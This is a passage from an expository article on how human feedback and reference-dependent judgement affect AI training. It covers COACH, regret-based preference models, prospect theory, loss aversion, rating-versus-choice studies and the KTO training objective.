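If the feedback is on an absolute scale and equals Q(s, a), the average update moves the policy in the direction that increases its expected reward. Advantage feedback subtracts V(s), which doesn't change the average update. V(s) is the same for every action in a given situation, and the actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so a push that applies equally to all of them cancels out.

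In a test on the robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kinds of feedback that COACH can exploit, so the test shows what the method can do but gives little evidence of how well it would work with ordinary users.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found that the original COACH could settle on suboptimal behaviour. It ignored the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. They proved that a corrected version converges when the feedback is the advantage, the reward for each step, or a yes or no about whether the action was right. The proofs assume that the trainer applies one of these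 schemes consistently, but the −18.3 for the unchanging dog suggests that real trainers may not follow the advantage formula so closely.

### Good teaching, with a condition

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that punishing an action that would once have earned a reward is a useful way to teach, though it may look inconsistent. Praising a middling action gives a poor learner an achievable goal, and withdrawing the praise later pushes it to improve further. Varying the size of the feedback shows which improvements matter most. Because feedback fades as good behaviour becomes habitual, the trainer can attend to whatever still needs work without having to declare that training is over.

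The changing scores are an error if a judge is using them to compare two dogs, because the same route should get the same score. A teacher who wants one dog to improve can let the scores change, provided that the learning method treats each score as a comment on the dog's current behaviour.

Each piece of feedback therefore has to stay paired with the policy the trainer was watching. Even during live training the match is imperfect, because trainers can't see how likely the learner is to take each action and have to estimate its usual behaviour from what they have seen. A trainer who happens to have watched a few unusually bad runs will be too generous.

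The match gets worse when a learner reuses old feedback. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to an agent that learned tasks in the video game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. To get more out of each comment, their method stores it and trains on it repeatedly. It also records how likely the agent was to take the action at the time, and multiplies later updates by

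current probability of the action / probability when the trainer saw it

This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes each action, but the feedback remains relative to the old behaviour. In the dog example, the early dog never took the shortest route, so its stored feedback contains +5.4 for the detour and nothing for the shortest route. Replaying that feedback would push a later, more skilled dog back towards the detour. The old reference point would do no harm if the early dog had tried every route, because it would apply equally to all of them and cancel out.

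The Minecraft agent was likely to leave such gaps because it always took the action it rated most probable. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory requires the agent to sample its actions at random, but they found that trainers struggled to interpret an agent that did so. Stored judgements of earlier versions of a chatbot can have the same gaps.

### Regret as an alternative

If the people who punished the unchanging dog were comparing its detour with the best possible route, their reference point had little to do with the dog's past. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a model of this kind for pairwise comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Most earlier work assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues suggest that they prefer the one with less regret,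 meaning the amount by which the clip falls short of optimal decisions. In a task without chance events:

regret = V\*(start) − [rewards during the clip + V\*(end)]

P(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1)

V\* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from a given position, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

One example compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5 and a crash has a reward of −50. The first clip has the larger sum of rewards, 0 against −5, because the crash hasn't happened yet. But the car started in a safe position, worth 0, and ended in one worth −50, so the regret is 50. In the second clip, the best possible result from the start was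 −5 and the car achieved it, so the regret is zero. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a simulated delivery task, where a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. The regret model did better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The average prediction error (the same kind of penalty used to train reward models) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These errors mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model about 54%.

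The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often than the other model when the researchers split the human preferences into small training sets. With large sets, both models always produced one.

The regret model's reference point is optimal behaviour, so it doesn't change as the learner improves. In the dog example, the detour has a regret of 4 at every stage. The model can therefore explain why people punished a dog that kept taking the detour, but not why they were kinder to a dog that had previously behaved worse. The advantage function can explain the kinder feedback but not the punishment. People may use both reference points, or switch between them depending on what the task brings to mind.

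People can also learn to judge by a particular standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get participants to judge clips by either regret or summed reward. They showed participants the calculated value for each clip, trained them to use the measure, or only reworded the question. The first two methods brought people's choices close to what the intended measure predicted, while rewording the question helped significantly only in some cases. Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a new task, where it failed for one of the two measures, possibly because applying it was tiring.

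Mistaking regret-based preferences for ordinary rewards does less harm than one might expect. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best action in every situation has zero regret and all others have more, so a learner that uses negative regret as its reward will still find the best policy. Errors in the estimates can cause problems, however. If the estimated total for some loop of actions is wrongly above zero, the learner can repeat that loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will try to end the task even when it should continue. Mistaking the preferences for rewards changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

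### Language models

The choice between these models makes little difference to training when a chatbot gives a single answer. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same situation, so V(s) cancels when raters compare them, like any other reference point that both answers share. Knox and colleagues conclude in their 2023 paper that the procedures behind ChatGPT and Llama 2 would produce the same language models whether people's preferences came from summed reward or from regret. The choice matters more in longer conversations. A clarifying question may give the user nothing at first but lead to a much better answer two turns later, and a rater may or may not take that into account.

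The cancellation doesn't apply to ratings of one answer at a time, such as a thumbs-up, so these could still depend on how good the chatbot's earlier answers were. To repeat the dog experiment with language models, researchers could give each person several sessions with a chatbot whose answers are poor, fair or excellent, then have everyone rate the same fair answer.

Recent work has concentrated on training methods instead. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that each clip needs a label saying which policy produced it. Their version of regret is

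V\*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

where μ is that policy. Knox and colleagues' version assumes that everything after the action goes as well as possible, while this one also counts the mistakes that the policy is likely to make later. A promising position can end badly because a weak policy wasted it. Without the label, a learner may put the bad result down to chance and draw the wrong conclusion about the position. Cho and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where it outperformed earlier methods.

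Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to two small Qwen3 language models. They compared their method, RePO, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They argue that DPO implicitly assumes the answers came from the model being trained, although they often came from other models. On Arena-Hard, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, the larger model won 60.1% of comparisons after training with RePO, 44.5% after DPO and 63.9% after KTO, a method based on prospect theory. On another test, AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model scored 36.6% with RePO and 34.7% with KTO.

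It isn't clear that knowing the source of each answer produced these gains. Kim and colleagues also tried a version of RePO that lacks this information and assumes that each answer's source would always have written exactly that answer. On Arena-Hard, the larger model scored 59.9% with this version, almost the same as with the full method. The preference data were synthetic and the judges were AI models, so the gains over DPO don't show whether human raters judge chatbot answers by regret.

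## Gains, losses and side-by-side comparison

In side-by-side comparison, the rater doesn't have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means, and a reference point that lowers the value of both answers equally drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. This avoids the problem of shifting standards only if the context lowers both values by the same amount and doesn't change the size of the gap between them. Prospect theory gives reasons to doubt both conditions.

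### When the gap stretches

Suppose the context multiplies the rater's impressions by some number k, as well as subtracting a reference point r:

[k × q(A) − r] − [k × q(B) − r] = k × [q(A) − q(B)]

The reference point cancels in a side-by-side comparison, but k still affects how often raters choose the better output. If A is better than B by 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time when k = 1, 88% when k = 2 and 62% when k = 0.5. A wins more often in all three cases, so a majority vote would come out the same.

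Labels for the strength of a preference are more sensitive to k. Suppose a rater calls a gap of up to 1.5 "slightly better", a gap of up to 3 "better" and anything larger "much better". A true gap of 2 normally counts as "better", but it becomes "slightly better" when k = 0.5 and "much better" when k = 2.

In Mellers and Birnbaum's experiment, extra dot patterns changed people's ratings but not their direct comparisons of darkness, so k may often stay close to 1 for impressions of a single quality. However, the strength labels are also a rating scale. A rater who has just seen several pairs with enormous gaps may save "much better" for gaps that large, even if each answer makes the same impression as before.

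This affects training when developers use the labels. Wang and colleagues asked annotators for one of three strengths, which they coded as m = 1, 2 or 3, and tried two ways of adding m to the usual penalty:

margin version: −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)

scaled version: −m × log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, changing the label from "slightly better" to "much better" raises the penalty from 1.3 to 3.0 in the margin version and from 0.7 to 2.1 in the scaled version. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can pick the better of two answers, the margin version scored 91.5, the same as a model trained without preference strengths, while the scaled version scored 92.7. The strength labels seem to contain some useful information, but the test can't show how much of the variation in them came from context.

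### A value function with a kink

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people normally think about small outcomes as gains and losses, not in terms of how much wealth they end up with. Prospect theory, which they had introduced in 1979, turns this into a function of x, the distance from the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated it as:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

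The exponent reduces sensitivity to changes further from the reference point, so a gain of 2 is valued at 1.84. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion and makes the curve more than twice as steep just below the reference point as just above it. Some training methods, such as KTO, use a function of this kind in their objective.

The figures are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums of money. Other problems in the same experiment show that shifting all the outcomes relative to the reference point changes how people trade one outcome against another. In one problem, people considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss grew by $30, the possible win had to grow by $62 to keep the gamble equally attractive. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to all the amounts, so that nobody could lose,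 a $30 drop in the worse outcome required a rise of only $29 in the better one.

The same thing could happen with AI outputs. Suppose two answers have qualities of 5 and 6, and v gives the scores for the Bradley–Terry formula. The parameters come from choices about money, so the percentages are only illustrative.

| Reference point | Value of the 5 | Value of the 6 | Difference | Raters choosing the 6 |
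|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.84 | 70% |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 6 | −2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 7 | −4.14 | −2.25 | 1.89 | 87% |

If raters care about only one quality, they always prefer the answer that has more of it, because the value function v rises with that quality throughout. Moving the reference point can make this preference stronger or weaker but can't reverse it.

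### Expectations as the reference point

Prospect theory needs some further assumption about where the reference point lies. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that it consists of what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if the salary makes them much richer than before. In their model:

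overall value = value of the outcome itself + gain or loss relative to expectations

A disappointed rater would therefore still give an answer some credit for its quality.

In the model, a person who is unsure what to expect compares the outcome with each possibility and averages the results. Suppose a rater thinks that a chatbot's next answer is equally likely to have a quality of 4 or 8, and losses count double. An answer of quality 6 is a gain of 2 compared with the 4 and a loss of 2 compared with the 8. The loss counts as 4, so the average is −1. A rater who confidently expected a 6 would feel neither gain nor loss. So raters may give an erratic chatbot less credit than a steady chatbot for an average answer.

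Kőszegi and Rabin also assume that the reference point lags behind what people know. Someone who learns that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel the loss five minutes later. If raters' reference points lag in the same way, telling them that a weaker model wrote the next batch might not lower their standard immediately.

In this model, gains and losses don't affect choices when people know exactly what will be available, because they plan to take the best option and so come to expect it. Raters don't know which two answers they will see next, so developers can't rely on this result.

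The evidence that people use expectations as reference points is mixed. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu cited experiments on both sides in a 2017 draft. In *Searching for the reference point* (2020), they offered people gambles worth up to a week's salary and found little support for expectations. The most common reference points were the status quo and a security level, the highest amount a person could be sure of getting by choosing the right gamble. The security level depends on the options on offer, so comparing options can itself create a reference point. The holiday-planning experiment is more relevant to chatbot ratings than gambles are, and it found that raised expectations lowered people's scores.

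### How a reference point can reverse a choice

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended prospect theory to choices without risk, where people trade one good quality against another and so can gain on one while losing on the other. They argue that a change of reference point often reverses people's preferences, because disadvantages weigh more than advantages.

Suppose that answer A to a medical question scores 8 for helpfulness and 4 for caution, while answer B scores 5 and 7. Both total 12, so a rater who adds the scores has no preference. Now suppose that the rater instead compares each score with a reference point and counts losses double. For simplicity, this example ignores the curvature.

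| Reference point (helpfulness, caution) | Value of A (8, 4) | Value of B (5, 7) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 | B wins by 3 |
| (8, 4) | 0 | −6 + 3 = −3 | A wins by 3 |
| (5, 4) | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| (8, 7) | −6 | −6 | Tie |

A rater used to cautious answers like B sees A as 3 points more helpful but 3 points less cautious, and the loss of caution counts double. For a rater used to answers like A, B's loss of helpfulness outweighs its gain in caution. If the reference point is low on both qualities or high on both, neither answer has an advantage. The reversal depends on the balance of qualities raters are used to, not on how high their overall standards are.

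This can happen even when the answers aren't equally good. If A scored 10 for helpfulness, its total would be 14 against B's 12. From a reference point of (5, 7), A's value would be 5 − 6 = −1, so B would still win. From (10, 4), A would win by 7.

Raters who have worked with a cautious model for months might keep choosing cautious answers, even if they would prefer a bolder model once they got used to it. Their choices would also be hard to combine with choices they made when they were used to a different model. A single Bradley–Terry score for each answer can't represent this change in preferences.

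Hardie, Johnson and Fader (1993), in *Reference Dependence, Loss Aversion and Brand Choice*, tested a version of the 1991 model on shoppers' purchase records, using a multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options. Adding reference points improved the fit, including in a later period that they had not used to estimate the model, and losses weighed significantly more than gains. However, if reference points come from past purchases, stable tastes can look like loss aversion, because a shopper with a lasting taste for some quality will keep buying brands that have it and rejecting brands that don't.

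Reading order might matter too. If the left-hand answer becomes the reference point for the right-hand one, then according to the table it should have an advantage whenever the two involve a trade-off. The available data don't show this advantage. In Wang and colleagues' data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, but the second also had the higher helpfulness rating more often, by a similar margin. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found the opposite imbalance, 43% for the first response and 37% for the second. The first responses also got somewhat higher scores when people rated each response on its own, so they were probably better. Neither study separately analyzed pairs with a trade-off, where the effect should appear.

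### The dispute over loss aversion

The size of the reversal depends on how much more losses weigh than gains. If losses count λ times as much, the familiar answer in the first two rows of the table wins by 3 × (λ − 1) points, which is 3 points when λ = 2 and 0 when λ = 1.

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses don't, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains. Critics of loss aversion often argue that status quo bias, a tendency to stick with what one has, could also explain many of the classic results. Someone who wouldn't find losing a mug especially painful may still refuse to sell it for the price they would pay to buy it, because they see no reason to trade.

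Several replies accept part of this criticism. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, call the conclusion overstated but the overall message worthwhile. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in a reply also titled *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, suggest that people may use several reference points at once, and that even the status quo isn't always neutral. A rater might compare an answer with one from an earlier model, the other answer on the screen and an ideal answer, and find a gain in one comparison and a loss in another.

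Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, answered with data from 17,720 people in five samples, including more than 3,000 millionaires. In one task, 360 recent car buyers could accept or refuse coin flips that would either win them €6 or lose them between €2 and €7. Someone who would risk losing €2 but not €3 got a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 6 / 3 = 2. The stakes are too small for a sensible fear of financial ruin to explain a refusal.

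The same buyers also put prices on safety, comfort, fuel economy and navigation systems, both as sellers giving up some of a feature and as people who didn't yet have it. This task is closer to the trade-off between helpfulness and caution. Buyers who knew more about a feature were less loss averse about that feature but not about the others. Mrkva and colleagues argue that people who know little about something have to form a preference on the spot, and that loss aversion arises partly from doing so. Status quo bias would more naturally predict that more experience would increase loss aversion, since owning and driving cars makes people more attached to what they have.

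People at every level of knowledge were still loss averse on average. If the pattern extends to AI outputs, doctors comparing the two medical answers should be less likely than crowdworkers to reverse their choice, though some may still do so.

Pooled estimates also support loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. But this average may not describe the people who rate AI outputs. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that about half were loss tolerant, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. For a loss-tolerant rater, the reversal would be in the opposite direction, favoring the unfamiliar answer.

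A large international study repeated the 1979 prospect theory experiments with almost the same methods. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion* describes it as the first test of the theory in so many countries. Many effects were weaker than in the original, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020). All the effects appeared in Australia and Hong Kong, but the share that appeared elsewhere fell as low as 77%. The study supports prospect theory in general better than it supports a λ of 2. Columbia's summary defines loss aversion as preferring a small certain outcome to a larger risky one, and people can have that preference even when no loss is possible.

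Even if Gal and Rucker are right, familiarity could still affect comparisons of AI outputs, because a rater with plain status quo bias would also favour the balance of qualities they are used to. Researchers could test for either bias by having one group of raters use a cautious chatbot for a week and another group use a bold one, then asking both groups to choose between A and B.

### Judging one answer or two

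Pairwise comparison also lets raters use one answer as a reference point for the other, which they can't do when they see only one answer. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing both options can reverse people's valuations. In his study, one second-hand music dictionary had 10,000 entries and was as good as new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27.

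Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People who see both dictionaries can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight. Hsee calls the two situations separate and joint evaluation.

In the wine-stain example, suppose one answer is beautifully written but omits the advice to test the detergent on a hidden patch, while another includes it but has two spelling mistakes. A rater who reads only the first answer may not notice the omission, and a rater who reads only the second will notice the spelling. The missing advice becomes obvious to a rater who sees the two answers side by side.

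In this case the comparison probably gives the better judgement, but joint evaluation can exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Hsee and Jiaying Zhang argued in 2004 that people comparing two options overestimate how much the difference will affect them when they live with only one. Chatbot users usually see a single answer, so if raters consistently choose answers with five examples over answers with four, training may make answers longer without making any user more satisfied. Side-by-side comparison may be the better guide to factual accuracy, while single ratings may better predict how pleasant an answer is to read.

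### Adding a worse answer

Some projects show raters more than two answers at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe how the developers of an early instruction-following model had people judge several answers to each prompt, then derived a comparison for every pair of answers. Each comparison therefore comes from a rater who was also looking at the other answers.

Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger sets, adding a third answer, C, should not change the odds between A and B. If half of raters choose A and half choose B, C can take votes from both but can't raise A's share above one half. In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found exceptions with consumer products. When they added an option worse than A in every respect but not worse than B in every respect, A's share went up. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, or decoy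 effect.

Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 model can produce the decoy effect if the decoy becomes the reference point. Suppose the decoy, C, scores 7 for helpfulness and 3 for caution. Compared with C, A gains 1 on each quality, for a value of 2. B gains 4 on caution but loses 2 on helpfulness, and the loss counts double, for a value of 0. A therefore leads by 2, although A and B were level before. A decoy that scored 4 for helpfulness and 6 for caution would give B the same lead.

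The effect may not be strong for text. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it was much less reliable when people saw pictures or sampled products than when they read a table of numbers. Chatbot answers don't come with scores for helpfulness and caution, so raters may not notice that C is worse than A on both. A rater who does notice might think better of A because it is the only answer that is clearly better than another on the screen.

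### Ratings and choices for the same answers

If the other answer in a pair acts as a reference point, people's ratings of single answers should sometimes contradict their choices between the same answers. Several studies have collected both ratings and choices for the same language-model outputs.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score individual answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, compare the same answers in pairs, either choosing one or calling them equal. The scores and the comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of the 500 pairs. About 33% would have matched by chance, given how often each method produced ties and wins.

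Most of the contradictions were mild, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner (45% of pairs). The two methods picked opposite winners in about 14% of pairs and the same winner in 27%. Bansal and colleagues also found that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality and that people disagreed more about which to choose. Random error would produce the same pattern, since even a small error can change the result of a close comparison.

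Hsee's theory predicts more specifically that people choosing between answers will give more weight to qualities that are hard to judge in isolation. The summary at the start of *Peering Through Preferences* seems consistent with this, as it describes people who rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy in comparisons. But in an example later in the paper, people chose an answer for its density after others had marked it down for the same quality. A few examples like these can't establish which qualities people weigh more heavily when they compare answers.

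The evaluation method also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI judge's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. When people compared the picks with another model's answers, the choice-trained system improved on random picking by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained system by 5.3. When people rated the picks, the improvements were about 4 points for the choice-trained system and 5 for the ratings-trained one. Each system seems to do better than the other when people evaluate it with the same kind of feedback it was trained on, though the last two figures are too close to mean much.

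The other two studies had the same people make both kinds of judgement:

| Study | Timing of the two judgements | What people saw when rating | Agreement between ratings and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Independent | One answer | Same result for 40.6% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Same sitting, ratings first | Both answers | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Different times | One answer | Same result for 60% of pairs, correlation of 0.55 |

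Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both answers while rating them, so even the ratings came from joint evaluation. The annotators stated a preference immediately afterwards and may have wanted it to match their ratings. Wang and colleagues also averaged the most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where annotators disagreed widely, which removes random error. The correlation of 0.90 therefore can't show that ratings and choices agree when people make them separately.

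Even so, people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Rounding can produce this result without a reference point. On a five-point scale, answers of quality 3.2 and 2.8 both get a 3, but a rater who sees them together can still pick the better one. In early experiments, however, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from ratings trained relatively poor reward models, and they suspected that annotators have different expectations when they rate answers individually than when they rank them.

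Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators, all on a graduate computer science course, rate single responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same responses in pairs, with the order reshuffled. There were 720 prompts with two responses each. Annotators' choices matched their own ratings 60% of the time, about as often as two different annotators made the same choice (59%). The items that caused the most disagreement in one task were mostly different from those in the other.

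Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and choices may measure different things. But no annotator did the same task twice, so we don't know how often people would have contradicted themselves without a change of format. If people who repeat a comparison a week later make the same choice only 65% of the time, the format has hardly any effect. Their other conclusion is more secure. They found no evidence that choices are more reliable than ratings, because agreement between annotators was about the same in both tasks.

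None of these studies gave people different reference points and then compared their choices. They show that the format can matter and that people are inconsistent, but coarse scales and random error could explain much of what they found.

### Choices that people didn't make

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) questions whether people have stable preferences between AI answers. Training usually assumes that preferences are "method-independent", meaning different ways of asking would reveal the same underlying values. Wu tested this with an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice.

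Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a new page showed the answer they had selected and asked them to justify it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice. People failed to point out 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the rejected answer, a muddled one that called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

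The experiment didn't compare ways of collecting preferences, so it doesn't directly test whether preferences depend on the method. Each person had already made a choice before the switch, and a developer would have recorded that choice correctly. People may also forget the wording of two unfamiliar answers while still having a stable preference between them. Some people probably noticed the switch and said nothing, since nine who had reported no switches described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The result is evidence that people's explanations of their choices are unreliable. It provides little evidence about reference points, because Wu didn't vary what people had seen or expected before choosing.

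Another of Wu's experiments suggests how much damage unstable choices could do. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels in a large set of human preferences. Most of the training signal survived when the reversed labels were the clearest preferences, but almost none did when they were the closest. Changing the reference point should also affect close pairs most, such as A and B in the medical example. The damage would probably be smaller than in Wu's experiment, though, because only close pairs with the right kind of trade-off would reverse, and Wu reversed them all.

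## Reference points written into training objectives

Prospect theory has also influenced how developers train language models. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), the method that won the most comparisons in Kim and colleagues' test on Arena-Hard, has a value function and a reference point in its training formula. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO*, partly because DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. KTO needs only single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable, and a company can collect these labels cheaply from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

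### How KTO works

KTO uses two copies of a language model: the policy, which changes during training, and a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the implied reward is

r = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy would write that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model would. If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. If training has made it less likely, r is negative.

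The reference point, z₀, is the divergence between the two models, which is the average r of the answers the policy itself would write. The value of an answer depends on its label:

desirable: v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀))

undesirable: v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r))

The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable answer and λ_U − v for an undesirable one, averaged over the data. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to choices about money caused numerical problems in training, so the logistic function σ replaces it. β, often 0.1, controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

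Suppose β = 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ = 4. A desirable answer with r = 10 is 6 above the reference point, so its value is σ(0.6) = 0.65 and its loss is 0.35. Training reduces this loss by making the answer even more likely. An undesirable answer with r = 1 is 2.7 times as likely as it was, but it is 3 below the reference point, so its value is σ(0.3) = 0.57 and its loss is 0.43. Training reduces this loss by making the answer less likely. With a reference point of zero, the undesirable answer's loss would have been 0.52.

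Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow because the policy would have to write many new answers. KTO instead pairs each answer in the current batch with the wrong prompt, so the wine-stain question might be paired with a soup recipe. It then averages the log ratios of these pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but suggest that a person's reference point would be too, because people give too much weight to outputs they have recently judged. This is a conjecture about raters, and the calculation doesn't use any record of what a rater has seen.

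KTO treats z₀ as a constant when it updates the policy. The label determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and the reference point affects only the strength of the push, which is proportional to

λ × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u = β × (r − z₀)

The push is strongest when r equals z₀. With β = 0.1, it falls to less than a fifth of its maximum when r is 30 above or below z₀. Under KTO, the policy therefore changes little in response to answers it has already learned, or to answers whose labels strongly contradict what it has learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this can protect training from wrong labels, but can also make the policy fail to learn from difficult examples.

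KTO differs from prospect theory in that the label, rather than the reference point, determines whether an answer is treated as a gain or a loss. The weight λ_U applies to every undesirable answer, whichever side of z₀ it falls on, and with the default weights there is no loss aversion.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a wider class that they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A training objective belongs to the class if it has the form

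loss = average of [a × v(r − reference point)] + constant

Here v is any function that never falls as its input rises, and a is a nonzero number that doesn't depend on either model. The implied reward r may include a scaling factor such as β. The reference point is the average implied reward of a set of alternative answers, and this set can differ between methods.

DPO fits this form because its loss is

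−log σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

The reference point is the implied reward of the rejected answer, v is the logarithm of σ, and a is −1. If β = 0.1, the chosen answer has r = 10, and the rejected one has r = 4, the loss is 0.44.

PPO-Clip, a common way of updating the policy in RLHF, also qualifies as a HALO. The proof uses a mixture of alternatives whose average implied reward is exactly zero. This is valid, but it shows how little the definition requires. A HALO need not weigh losses more than gains, and nobody has to have used its reference point when judging an answer. DPO's membership in the class is therefore more a fact about its algebra than about the people who supplied the preferences.

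Being a HALO might still be useful in practice. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and a simplified version of PPO, which are both HALOs, with two methods that are not. The HALOs did at least as well at every model size, and significantly better at 13 billion parameters and above. But the four methods differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether being HALOs caused the better results, and the researchers say that the question is hard to answer.

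### How well KTO performs

In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Human judges compared each method's outputs with the answers in an existing dataset. They preferred KTO's output in 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO's in 62.1% of another 214. Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed parts of the formula and tested the resulting models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and a mixture of hard reasoning problems (BBH):

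| Training method | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with desirable answers at half weight | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about 4 points, but KTO still beat DPO comfortably without it, so most of the advantage must have come from something else. Halving the weight of desirable answers makes undesirable ones count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the usual estimates of human loss aversion. This setting gave the worst BBH score in the table, though the score on a programming test rose slightly. For most purposes, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones.

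Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with the same code and data for every method, using preference pairs built from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems. KTO scored higher than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters (51.2% against 49.1%) but lower at 7 billion (80.2% against 83.9%). None of the 20 objectives Li tested at the smaller size, including KTO, was significantly better than standard DPO.

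Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models and had an AI judge score their conversations. The models averaged 4.84, 6.33 and 7.35 before this training, 4.70, 6.31 and 7.28 after KTO, and 4.70, 6.45 and 7.39 after DPO. KTO didn't improve any model's score, but it made preferred and rejected answers the easiest to tell apart using the models' internal activity. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, although KTO's default weights don't include any.

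*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared KTO with ordinary fine-tuning on factual questions. On one set of questions, KTO was about a point more accurate with two of the models and 2.5 points less accurate with the third. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that KTO clearly beat DPO on Arena-Hard. How KTO ranks against other methods seems to depend on the model and the task.

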